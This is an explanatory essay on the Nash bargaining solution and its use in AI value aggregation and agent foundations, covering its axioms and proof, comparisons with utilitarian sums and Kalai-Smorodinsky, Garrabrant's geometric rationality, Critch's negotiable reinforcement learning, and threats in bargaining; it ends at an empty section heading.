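# The Nash bargaining solution in AI value aggregation and agent foundations

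## What does the Nash bargaining solution choose, and how does it differ from adding up utilities?

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one agreement when several parties could all gain from a deal but want different deals. The mathematician John Nash published it in 1950, and his examples included wage talks and trade between nations. Each party's gain from an agreement is how much better off that party would be than with no deal. The solution is the agreement that gives the largest product when all the parties' gains are multiplied together.

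The same problem arises in artificial intelligence when one system has to act for many people whose preferences conflict, a task called value aggregation. It also arises in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents should reason and choose, when two agents with different goals need to settle on an outcome. The obvious alternative to Nash's rule is to add up everyone's utility and choose the option with the largest total. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes adding up as the most commonly accepted method in the behavioural sciences, philosophy and AI development, and remarks that it looks like the "theory-neutral" choice. A small example will show that it is less neutral than it looks.

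### Utilities, deals and fallbacks

Alice and Bob must divide 10 units of some good, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice's utility is the number of units she gets, and Bob's is the square root of the number he gets. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same pair of functions in a tariff negotiation.

These are von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities, which represent a person's preferences over lotteries. The utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Here they reflect attitudes to risk. Alice is indifferent between 5 units for certain and a coin toss for all 10 or nothing, while Bob would accept as little as 2.5 units for certain instead of the same toss. The utilities don't measure which of them wants the good more. A VNM scale has an arbitrary zero and unit,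 like a temperature scale, so if all of Bob's utilities are multiplied by 10, they still represent the same preferences.

The feasible set, S, contains every pair of utilities that Alice and Bob can reach together, including through lotteries between agreements. These lotteries make S convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The disagreement point, d, is the pair of utilities they get without a deal, here (0, 0). An outcome is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Every division that uses all 10 units is Pareto optimal, even if Alice or Bob takes everything, so Pareto optimality alone doesn't determine how to divide them.

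The model includes nothing about the situation except S and d. Kıbrıs points out that two negotiations with the same S and d must therefore get the same answer, however different they are physically, and that critics have objected to this. If Alice grew the food herself, that affects the answer only to the extent that it changes what she can get with or without Bob.

### Four conditions and one formula

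Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and asked what rule would meet them. Write F(S, d) for the chosen point, with F₁ and F₂ for the two parties' utilities there. In their modern form the conditions are:

1. Pareto optimality: no point of S is better than F(S, d) for one party and at least as good for the other.
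2. Symmetry: if swapping the two parties leaves S and d unchanged, then F₁ = F₂.
3. Scale invariance: if one replaces a party's utility u by au + b, with a > 0, the chosen utility changes by the same formula, so the actual agreement stays where it was.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if T is a part of S that still contains F(S, d), then F(T, d) = F(S, d). Striking out options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

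Nash numbered only three of these as conditions on the solution. Scale invariance comes in through his treatment of utility, where he sets the no-cooperation outcome at zero and leaves each party's unit free. Exactly one rule satisfies all four. Among the points that leave nobody below the fallback, it picks the one that maximises the Nash product:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

With more than two parties, the product includes every party's gain. For Alice and Bob, it is x√(10 − x), where x is Alice's share. This is largest at x = 20/3, which gives Alice 6.67 units and Bob 3.33. The product is then 12.17, compared with 11.18 for an even split.

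Bob does worse because he is more averse to risk. With a linear utility like Alice's, he would have got 5 units, and Kıbrıs cites a general result that a party's Nash payoff rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The formula assumes that the true utilities are already known, but Bob has a reason to lie about his, because he would get 5 units if he could pass himself off as indifferent to risk. Kıbrıs reports that under the Nash rule each party does best, whatever the other does, by declaring the least risk-averse version of its preferences.

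Without the symmetry requirement, the weighted Nash solution is also possible. It maximises (u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂, where the exponents p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and represent bargaining power or importance. If Bob's exponent is 2/3 and Alice's is 1/3, they split the good evenly.

### Why only the product passes

In a half-page proof, Nash shifts both utility scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). He then rescales each party's utility, which scale invariance permits, so that the point of S with the largest product u₁u₂ is (1, 1). No point of S can now have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If some point (a, b) did, then because S is convex, the parties could also reach the point a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) to (a, b). The product there is 1 + ε(a + b − 2) plus a term in ε², so it exceeds 1 for small enough ε. But (1, 1) has the largest product in S, so no such point (a, b) exists.

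All of S therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. We can enclose S in a square that has one side along that line and is symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂. If the whole square were feasible, the solution would lie on the diagonal by symmetry, and at (1, 1) by Pareto optimality. Since S is a subset of the square and contains (1, 1), independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that (1, 1) is also the solution for S.

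In the example, the rescaling divides Alice's utility by 6.67 and Bob's by 1.83. An even split then gives the point (0.75, 1.22), approximately. Its coordinates add up to 1.97, so it is just under the line.

Nash meant his solution to describe what rational bargainers would expect to get. An arbitrator can also treat it as advice, as does anyone who uses it to build a system that serves several people. As a description, it has independent support from Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which two parties take turns making offers. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the model's equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle, from impatience or the risk of breakdown, becomes negligible. This is evidence about how patient bargainers would behave, but only weak support for the claim that the result is fair.

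### The same ten units under other rules

Adding the utilities instead gives x + √(10 − x), which peaks at x = 9.75. Bob gets only a quarter of a unit, because beyond that each further unit is worth less than 1 to him, while it is always worth 1 to Alice. Multiplying Bob's utility by 10 doesn't change his preferences over lotteries, but it moves the peak of the sum to x = 0, where Bob gets everything. The product becomes 10 times larger at every point, so its peak stays at x = 6.67.

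Even a defender of the sum can agree that people's VNM utilities must be put on a common scale before they are added. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* identifies comparability between people's VNM utilities as an implicit assumption of the classical sum, and the preferences themselves don't supply it. One mechanical repair is to rescale each party's utility to run from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best before adding. Alice then gets 7.5 units. The choice no longer depends on arbitrary units, but the rescaling doesn't explain why the distance from worst to best should count equally for everyone.

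Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) proposes the best-known alternative to the Nash solution that is also unaffected by rescaling utilities. This solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Alice's maximum utility is 10 and Bob's is √10, and the largest fraction both can get at once is 0.618. Alice therefore gets 6.18 units and Bob gets 3.82.

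Here is how many units Alice receives under each rule, in the original problem and with one thing changed at a time:

| Rule | Original problem | Bob's utility × 10 | Alice can get 4 units without a deal | Alice may receive at most 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.67 | 6.67 | 8.00 | 6.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.18 | 6.18 | 7.71 | 4.97 |
| Plain sum | 9.75 | 0 | 9.75 | 7.00 |

A better fallback helps Alice under both bargaining rules but doesn't change what she gets under the sum. As Kıbrıs observes, the sum can therefore leave a party worse off than no deal. If Bob's utility were multiplied by 10 and Alice had a fallback worth 4 units, the sum would give her nothing, and she would do better to refuse the deal. A drawback of taking the fallback into account is that a party may try to move the disagreement point by threats. Nash (1953) added such threats to the theory in *Two-Person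 Cooperative Games*.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights

A theorem from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supports adding up utilities. It assumes that each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the VNM axioms, that the group's ranking does too, and that the group's ranking respects unanimity: if a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and it is better for the group if it is also better for someone. It follows that the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an accessible proof.

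The core of the proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, Alice and Bob either both get a prize or both get nothing. In the second, exactly one of them gets a prize, and the coin decides who. Each has a half chance of a prize either way, so each is indifferent between the tosses, and by unanimity so is the group. The group values a toss at the average of its outcomes' values. If it values "both get nothing" at zero, then half the value of both winning equals half the value of Alice winning alone plus half the value of Bob winning alone. The group's value for both winning is therefore the sum of its values for each winning alone.

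Using the Nash product to rank lotteries for a group breaks the second assumption. Giving everything to either Alice or Bob scores zero, because the other gains nothing. A coin toss between those two outcomes scores above zero, because each person then has an expected gain. No VNM ranking can put a mixture of two equally good options above both of them, because the independence axiom requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries not change which is preferred. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list the denial of independence among the standing objections to Harsanyi's premises, along with doubts about applying unanimity to uncertain prospects. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, defends the product on related grounds.

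For any single decision, however, the product and the theorem are compatible. Every Pareto optimal point of a convex feasible set maximises some weighted sum of utilities, because some straight line touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side. The Nash point is Pareto optimal, so it maximises a weighted sum too. Nash's proof gives the weights. The line is u₁ + u₂ = 2 in rescaled units, so in the original units each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. This is 1/6.67 for Alice and 1/1.83 for Bob, so one unit of Bob's utility counts as much as 3.65 units of Alice's. Maximising u_A + 3.65u_B therefore gives Alice 6.67 units, the same as the Nash solution.

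The fact that a rational group must maximise a weighted sum is therefore no objection to Nash. The two approaches differ in where the weights come from and whether they stay fixed when the options change. Suppose the amount to divide rises to 20 units. A planner who keeps the weights at 1 and 3.65 will still give Bob 3.33 units and give all the extra to Alice, who ends up with 16.67. The Nash solution gives Alice 13.33 and Bob 6.67, and the implied weight on Bob rises to 5.16.

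Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, the weights depend on a prior moral judgement about how good it is for one person to have her best outcome while the other has his worst. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* discusses the theorem under the heading "imaginary prices", which fits because a weight works as a rate of exchange between one person's utility and another's. Harsanyi's planner must set this rate before looking at the options, while Nash's arbitrator derives it afterwards. The arbitrator never has to compare Alice's welfare with Bob's, but must accept a rate that changes with the available options and the fallback.

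### Options that nobody takes

Most of the controversy over Nash's conditions concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the name "contraction independence" because the usual name presumes that the deleted options are irrelevant. Nash argued for the condition by saying that two people who think a bargain is fair should be willing to agree in advance not to consider some of the other bargains. But Thomson reports that Nash had misgivings by 1953, and that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected a few years later that some deletions look biased against one party and seem to call for an adjustment.

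Diffractor, who writes pseudonymously about bargaining between agents, has made the complaint more vivid. Options that heavily favour one side are bargaining chips, because Alice can offer to drop her greediest demands if Bob drops his. Removing only Alice's chips should therefore weaken her position. Yet barring her from getting more than 7 units does not change what she gets under the Nash rule, while under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule she gets 1.21 units less, because the limit lowers her best possible outcome but not Bob's.

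Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with a monotonicity condition, which says that a party should not end up worse off when new options appear, provided nobody else's best possible outcome changes. The Nash solution violates this condition. Suppose the 10 units come in two sealed crates of 5, so that the only possible divisions are all to Alice, all to Bob, or one crate each, plus lotteries among these. The Nash solution gives them one crate each. If they can open the crates, any division becomes possible. Neither party's best outcome changes, and for any level of utility Alice might demand, Bob can now have at least as much as before. But the Nash solution now gives Alice 6.67 units and Bob 3.33, which leaves Bob worse off. This happens because Bob now loses only half as much utility as before when Alice gets slightly more than half the units, and the division that maximizes the product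 depends on the rate at which one party's utility can be traded for the other's near the solution. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both gain when the crates are opened.

A defender of Nash can reply that someone has to write the list of options, and the answer should not depend on whether they include options that nobody will pick. Suppose Alice may receive at most 7 units, and we then add the option of giving her all 10. Neither rule selects the new option, but adding it moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from 4.97 to 6.18. Under that rule, a party can therefore gain by getting extravagant proposals onto the list. *independence and implementation (2011)*, a short commentary on the theory, attributes a version of this defence to Nash himself, arguing that people seldom know which alternatives are available and that a proposed compromise competes only with similar ones.

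The strength of the reply depends on what the list of options represents. If the options are facts about the world, such as what Alice's firm could really extract from Bob's, they are real bargaining chips and Diffractor's objection seems right. But when an AI system chooses a policy for a group, its designer decides which policies to consider, and that decision would matter a great deal under a rule whose result shifts with options nobody chooses. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, offer a reading that suits this case, in which the agreements a group reaches reveal a preference of the group as a whole. It is natural to expect a single chooser to make the same choice after unchosen options are deleted, but much less natural to expect this of two people haggling.

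The product also depends less on Nash's condition than his proof suggests. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, weakens the condition and still gets weighted products of normalised utilities. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, replaces it with a principle of justice due to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, under which one outcome beats another if it would be better for everyone, possibly after the parties swap places. For example, the even split gives utilities of 5 and 2.24. Rescaling Alice's utility by 0.35 changes the even split to (1.75, 2.24) and puts the Nash point at (2.33, 1.83). Swapping the parties' positions at the Nash point gives (1.83, 2.33), and both utilities are higher than in the even split. Such a rescaling exists for every feasible point with a smaller product than the Nash point, and for no others.

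Mariotti's argument still needs scale invariance, because it must treat the 0.35 as only a change of units. Someone who thinks Alice's and Bob's welfare can be compared will reject this, and does not need a rule designed to avoid the comparison.

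## Can an AI that serves several people be fair to them and still act as one rational agent?

Scott Garrabrant reaches the Nash solution from the opposite view, that comparing people's utilities makes no sense because only their preferences are real. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), he uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which you choose for a group without knowing which member you are. A utilitarian behind the veil maximises the average of everyone's expected utility, weighted by the probability of being each person. An egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, maximises the expected utility of whoever does worst.

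The utilitarian needs a probability of being each person and a unit for each person's utility, while the egalitarian needs a zero point and a unit for each person. If the units are badly chosen, either one can give nearly everything to one person. In Garrabrant's example, the utilitarian favors Cookie Monster because he gets a bazillion units of utility per cookie, and the egalitarian favors Oscar the Grouch because his utility never rises above a bazillionth.

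### Units that make the two ideals agree

Garrabrant thinks we have some idea how to set the probabilities and the zero points, but no idea how to set the units. He therefore picks the units that make the utilitarian and the egalitarian choose the same option.

We can start with any units and find the option that maximises the expected logarithm of utility, where the expectation is over who we might be. With two equally likely people, this option has the largest product of utilities, so it is the Nash solution. Unequal probabilities give the weighted Nash solution. Changing someone's unit only adds a constant to the logarithm, so it doesn't change which option is chosen. We can then set the units so that everyone gets exactly 1 at that option.

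Nash's proof uses the same utility scale and shows that no option can have an average utility above 1, so the utilitarian is satisfied. This means nobody can get more than 1 unless someone else gets less than 1, so the egalitarian is satisfied too. Splitting Alice and Bob's 10 units evenly fails both tests on this scale, because total utility is lower and Alice gets less than 1.

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld asked whether Garrabrant had shown that no other outcome has this property. Garrabrant hadn't, and he corrected the post. His counterexample has three people. The first can have any utility up to 1 whatever the others get, while the other two must share along a curve. If the first person's unit always makes that person the worst off, giving them their maximum also maximises the minimum, however the others share. Suitable units for the other two can then make almost any division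 between them the utilitarian choice. The outcome is unique if everyone must also end up with equal utility. If that utility is set to 1, no outcome has an average above 1, because this one maximises the average. The average logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so it is at most log 1 = 0, which this outcome reaches. It therefore maximises the expected logarithm, and only the Nash utilities do that.

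Garrabrant chose the units to produce the agreement, so the agreement is not evidence that the units measure anything. The argument should appeal to someone who is drawn to both ideals and has no other scale to offer. It also concerns preferences, which may differ from welfare. Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the comments that most utilitarians would not feel obliged to make paperclips if 99.99% of agents wanted them, and Garrabrant agreed that he should have specified preference utilitarianism.

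### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant accepts that ranking lotteries by the product violates the independence axiom, and he rejects the axiom. His example is a married couple, considered as one agent, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston.

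For example, suppose Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and Bob's are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.504 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If they have to pick one of the two cities outright, they pick Boston. When they also have a chance of California, Atlanta is the better fallback. The last two plans contain the same 80% chance of California, so by the independence axiom that chance should not affect the choice between Boston and Atlanta. It does here because it already gives Bob good prospects, so fairness favours Alice if California falls through.

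The usual objection to such preferences is that a bookmaker can exploit them. Suppose the offer never comes, and someone proposes to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they now compare only the two cities, they will pay for a plan that they had ranked lower and could have chosen for free. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they agreed on a policy for both cases, and Bob can accept a loss in this one in return for doing so well in the other. Garrabrant calls this being updateless: the couple still care about the California case after they learn that it didn't happen. He thinks they should follow the policy they would have agreed on beforehand, even if they didn't think about it in time.

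*On The Independence Axiom*, a later defence of the same position, connects this reply to an older debate. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what is still possible. An agent that carries out its plans but also considers what is no longer possible can violate independence without losing money to the bookmaker. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

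### Two AIs that want to merge

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, had earlier described a case with two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes the item it wants, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half each.

Suppose two AIs with different goals consider handing everything to a new AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. An AI that knew its own goal was less likely to succeed would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that tossed a coin between the goals, since each goal would then have about a half chance of being chosen. But a successor that preferred the toss to pursuing either goal outright would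 violate the independence axiom, so two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational under standard decision theory.

The chance each AI would demand depends on how likely it is to win a war. If the paperclip AI had a 30% chance of winning and the staple AI had 50%, the Nash solution would give paperclips a 40% chance and staples 60%.

### Is the coin toss worth anything?

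Harsanyi's theorem is the main objection to valuing the coin toss. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* uses a two-person example to show what a group gives up by obeying the VNM axioms. An impartial group doesn't care which person has utility 2 and which has 0, so a coin toss between those two outcomes is exactly as good as either. But each person's expected utility under the toss is 1, the same as in a world where both have 1 for certain. A group that obeys the axioms must therefore be indifferent between (2, 0) and (1, 1), even though the product of the utilities is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

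Some critics conclude that the Nash product is a procedure for settling disputes and that nobody should call its results a couple's preferences. Garrabrant responded by asking whether such a critic thinks Bob has preferences and, if so, how Bob differs from the couple. Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for a single person to treat competing desires in the same way.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) defends the axioms. Peitler calls a bargaining solution rational if it selects the options that some VNM preference ranks highest, and he proves that the Nash solution fails this test. Suppose the best available options give the two parties utilities of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the arbitrator may not randomise. The utilities in each option have a product of 0.5, so the Nash rule selects both options. Once the arbitrator may toss a coin between them, the rule selects only the toss, which gives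 each party an expected utility of 0.75 and raises the product to 0.5625. For a VNM arbitrator, an option that was best can't stop being best just because lotteries become available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also fails the test. Peitler instead proposes adding up utilities after setting each party's utility to 0 for disagreement and 1 for its best outcome.

Peitler also tries to explain away the appeal of tossing a coin. People may feel better about losing a public toss than about being passed over, but then the toss changes what they get, so we should imagine a secret toss to remove that effect. A coin is also a natural way to break ties, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite, but a VNM arbitrator can use it for either purpose. Peitler doubts that we would still give up rationality for a coin toss once we set these reasons aside.

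This is fairly persuasive for an arbitrator who can impose a decision. It seems weaker for Wei Dai's AIs, which have no arbitrator and no hurt feelings, and which won't join without a decent chance of success. Treating the coin as a tie-breaker won't satisfy them either, because with equal weights, a slight difference in difficulty between making paperclips and making staples breaks the tie.

### Redescription and compensation

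Another way to save the axiom is to say that the couple never broke it. "Atlanta after losing the California job" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", and if they value the two differently, an ordinary utility function can represent their choices. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that this move can make any behaviour fit the axiom, so the axiom no longer rules anything out. A more specific difficulty, judging by the numbers above, is that the redescribed outcome would have to include how likely the California offer had been, as well as the fact that it never came. This is because the couple's best fallback switches from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of California passes one in eight.

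Garrabrant assumes that Alice and Bob can't efficiently transfer utility to each other. If they could do so at a fixed rate, he agrees that they should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other afterwards. Bob could, for example, pay Alice for moving to Boston, and both might be better off than under a plan that sends them to Atlanta. Garrabrant made the decision a large one so that such compensation wouldn't obviously be possible.

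The conflict between maximizing the sum and maximizing the product shrinks when an AI's principals (the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts) can pay each other, but it remains for things that money can't offset. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide tokens that are worth far more to Bob. Say there are 100 tokens, and Alice can exchange each for a cent while Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents. If Bob can also pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and they get $500 million each. Maximizing the sum would also give Bob all the tokens, but maximizing the product determines how to share the money as well. One commenter thought this too generous to Alice, since she would get no more if she could exchange tokens at Bob's rate.

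### Keeping to the agreed policy

A more serious objection is that fairness at each step can make everyone's prospects worse. Suppose an AI chooses for Alice and Bob after a fair coin toss. After heads it can give them utilities of (10, 1) or (4, 4), and after tails (1, 10) or (4, 4). If it maximises the product of their utilities after seeing the coin, it picks (4, 4) each time, because 16 is more than 10, and each has an expected utility of 4. If it had committed to the unequal options before the toss, each would have an expected utility of 5.5. Letting it randomise between the options after the toss, while still maximising the product, raises each person's expected utility only to 4.5.

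Garrabrant's reply covers this case, since an updateless agent would choose the whole policy before the toss. But his agent seems to need a long memory, because what is fair now depends on past chances.

A simpler method is for the couple to add up their utilities with the weights that the Nash solution implies, which are 1 divided by each person's gain. Their best policy gives Alice 0.6 and Bob 0.84, so a unit of Alice's utility counts 1.4 times as much as a unit of Bob's. If they keep those weights, California scores 1.7, Atlanta 1.6 and Boston 1.2. They will move to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, and they will turn down the penny trade without having to remember anything about California. After the agreement they behave as an ordinary VNM agent. Wei Dai's AIs can do something similar by tossing a coin that both trust and then building a successor that pursues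 only the winner's goals, although the loser will have a strong incentive to back out.

So an AI can set the weights fairly and then act rationally by keeping them. Fairness and rationality conflict again when something unforeseen happens. If the weights stay fixed, one person may get all of a windfall. If the parties bargain again, they restore fairness but can make the same mistake as the AI that waited for the coin. Garrabrant tries to avoid both problems by appealing to the policy they would have agreed on. That leaves open how far back the imagined agreement should go, and so whether it should also make up for luck that Bob had before he met Alice.

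*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a 2025 restatement of Garrabrant's view, turns that view into a step-by-step design. Each agent uses its own model of the world to estimate its fallback and its gains, and the agents then choose the lottery over actions with the largest Nash product. The post finds the couple's behaviour wise, but it lists as open questions how to calculate fallbacks for many agents and how to make such an agent consistent enough to "truly prevent Dutch books". It also finds that when two groups bargain internally and then with each other, the result can differ from the one all their members would reach in a single bargain. An AI's choice could then depend on whether it counted a household of four as one party or four.

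### Principals who disagree about the facts

So far Alice and Bob have agreed about the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two principals who don't. They have different goals and beliefs about how the world works, and each knows what the other believes. They might be two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI together instead of racing each other. A policy specifies what the machine does after every possible series of observations. Whether a policy is Pareto optimal now depends on how good each principal expects it to be, given their own beliefs.

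Critch proves that any such policy must follow a particular rule. Give the principals starting weights w₁ and w₂. At each step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂]

P₁ is the probability, under the first principal's beliefs, of what the machine has observed given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility under the same beliefs. The second principal's terms are defined the same way. The principal who predicted the observations better therefore gains influence over what the machine tries to achieve.

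The proof describes a single decision-maker that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In one, the first principal's beliefs are true and their goals are the right ones; in the other, the second principal's are. The variable that links beliefs to goals in this way is, as Critch says, a fiction. Each principal's starting weight is the prior probability of that principal's world, and ordinary Bayesian updating changes it. The machine can therefore act as a single expected-utility maximiser, but only by treating a question of fact as if it also settled whose goals matter.

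Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they start with equal weights and the camera shows red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets all of it. Bob gets the whole cake if the camera shows green. Before they switch the robot on, each expects 27 from this policy and only 20 from an even split.

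No machine with fixed weights can match this. If it puts less than a third of the weight on Alice, it always gives Bob the whole cake. If it puts between a third and two thirds on her, it always splits the cake, and if it puts more than two thirds on her, it always gives her the whole cake. At exactly a third or two thirds, two of these options tie, and even if the machine breaks the tie by colour, either Alice or Bob expects less than 27.

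Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and tested it in FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent walks to a goal square. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square. In a world without slipping, the agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. Eight successes have a probability of 1 under the first principal's beliefs and about 0.17 under the second's, so the first principal's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the slippery world, the agent's first move slipped. The first principal had believed this was impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once.

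Desai and colleagues also simulated how the losing side would see its prospects. In the world without slipping, the second principal expected to do well until frame 9, when its estimate fell sharply. The researchers acknowledge that losing parties may want to end the cooperation at such a point. The simulation confirms that the algorithm's behavior matches the theorem, but gives no evidence about whether people would stay in the deal. One NIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often prefer a fairer result. Another pointed out that the agent plans with models it already has, which isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

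### Which Pareto optimal policy?

Critch describes the Pareto optimal policies but does not say which one to choose or how to set the disagreement point. He notes that one Pareto optimal policy serves the first principal and ignores the second. He also warns that such policies may leave a principal worse off than having no deal, and that principals may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or misreport their beliefs, to get more weight.

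Nash's rule could fill this gap, and *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests something close to it, replacing the weighted sum with a product of gains over a baseline without trade. In the cake example, suppose neither person gets any cake without a deal. The product is then 27 × 27 = 729 for the bet and 400 for the even split. Another Pareto optimal policy splits the cake on red and gives it all to Bob on green. Under that policy Alice expects 18 and Bob 29, for a product of 522. The bet is the Nash solution, and Critch's machine will carry it out for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

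Alice and Bob both want the bet, but only because they hold contradictory beliefs about the camera, so their agreement may not make it a good idea. The economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler raised the same concern using the example of a duel that both men want to fight because each is sure he will win. They would require a group to respect unanimity only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities. This dispute is part of what Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call Bayesian social aggregation, which aims at collective decisions that are both rational and democratic.

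The objection is strong in the cake example. If Alice and Bob share any single probability q for red, the bet gives Alice an expected 30q and Bob 30(1 − q), while an even split gives each of them 20. The bet's payoffs add up to 30, so at least one of them expects 15 or less. The Nash product of the bet is therefore at most 225, compared with 400 for the even split.

Critch can answer that his principals already know each other's beliefs and have chosen not to change their minds, and that they have less reason to build a machine together if it excludes their bets. That seems right for two countries that could each reject the deal. The argument is much less convincing for an AI that chooses on behalf of people who have no say, because their mistakes about the camera would be an odd reason to leave one of them without cake.

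## What happens when the parties can make threats, cannot communicate, or disagree about what is fair?

Critch left open how to set the disagreement point. Under the Nash solution, a party that can make a breakdown worse for the other side gets more without offering anything. Suppose Alice and Bob split 10 units again, but both now value units linearly, so they get 5 each if a breakdown would leave them with nothing. Alice then commits to an action that would leave her with −1 and Bob with −5 if talks break down. The product to maximise becomes (x + 1)(15 − x), where x is Alice's share, and it peaks at x = 7. Bob gives up 2 units to avoid a loss he would not have faced without Alice's threat.

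In this example, Alice's share is 5 plus half the difference between her breakdown utility and Bob's, so she gains from any threat that would hurt Bob more than her, even if it would hurt her badly. If Bob makes the same threat back, they return to an even split, but each would lose 6 if the talks failed. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Alice also gains from her threat, but only 0.77 units.

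### Threats as moves in a game

In Nash's 1953 theory, each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. These threats set the disagreement point from which the parties apply the Nash solution, so each party chooses its threat for its effect on the final split.

Bargaining under threats can leave someone worse off than if nobody had bargained. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with two players who get 3 each if both act in their own interest given what the other does. The second player also has a move that would leave the first with −3 and the second with 2. When the second player threatens to use it, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75.

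The theory is simpler when utility is transferable, meaning that the parties can pay each other in something they all value linearly, such as money. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the main older solutions, including Nash's, then all give the same answer. They compute it by splitting the game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If an outcome pays Alice A and Bob B, each of them gets (A + B)/2 in the cooperative part. In the competitive part, Alice gets (A − B)/2 and Bob gets (B − A)/2. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is half the largest possible total payoff plus what that player gets when the two play the competitive part against each other.

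Diffractor illustrates this with two hot-dog sellers. Alice earns twice as much per customer as Bob, the beach has twice as many customers as the airport, and sellers in the same place share the customers equally. These profits, with Alice's first, fit the example:

| | Bob at the beach | Bob at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the beach | 100, 50 | 200, 50 |
| Alice at the airport | 100, 100 | 50, 25 |

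The largest total is 250, with Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport, so the cooperative part gives them 125 each. In the competitive part, Alice tries to maximise half the difference between their profits and Bob tries to minimise it. Both go to the beach, where half the difference is 25. The CoCo value is therefore 150 for Alice and 100 for Bob. In practice, Alice takes the beach, earns 200 and pays Bob 50 to go to the airport.

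### Games without payments

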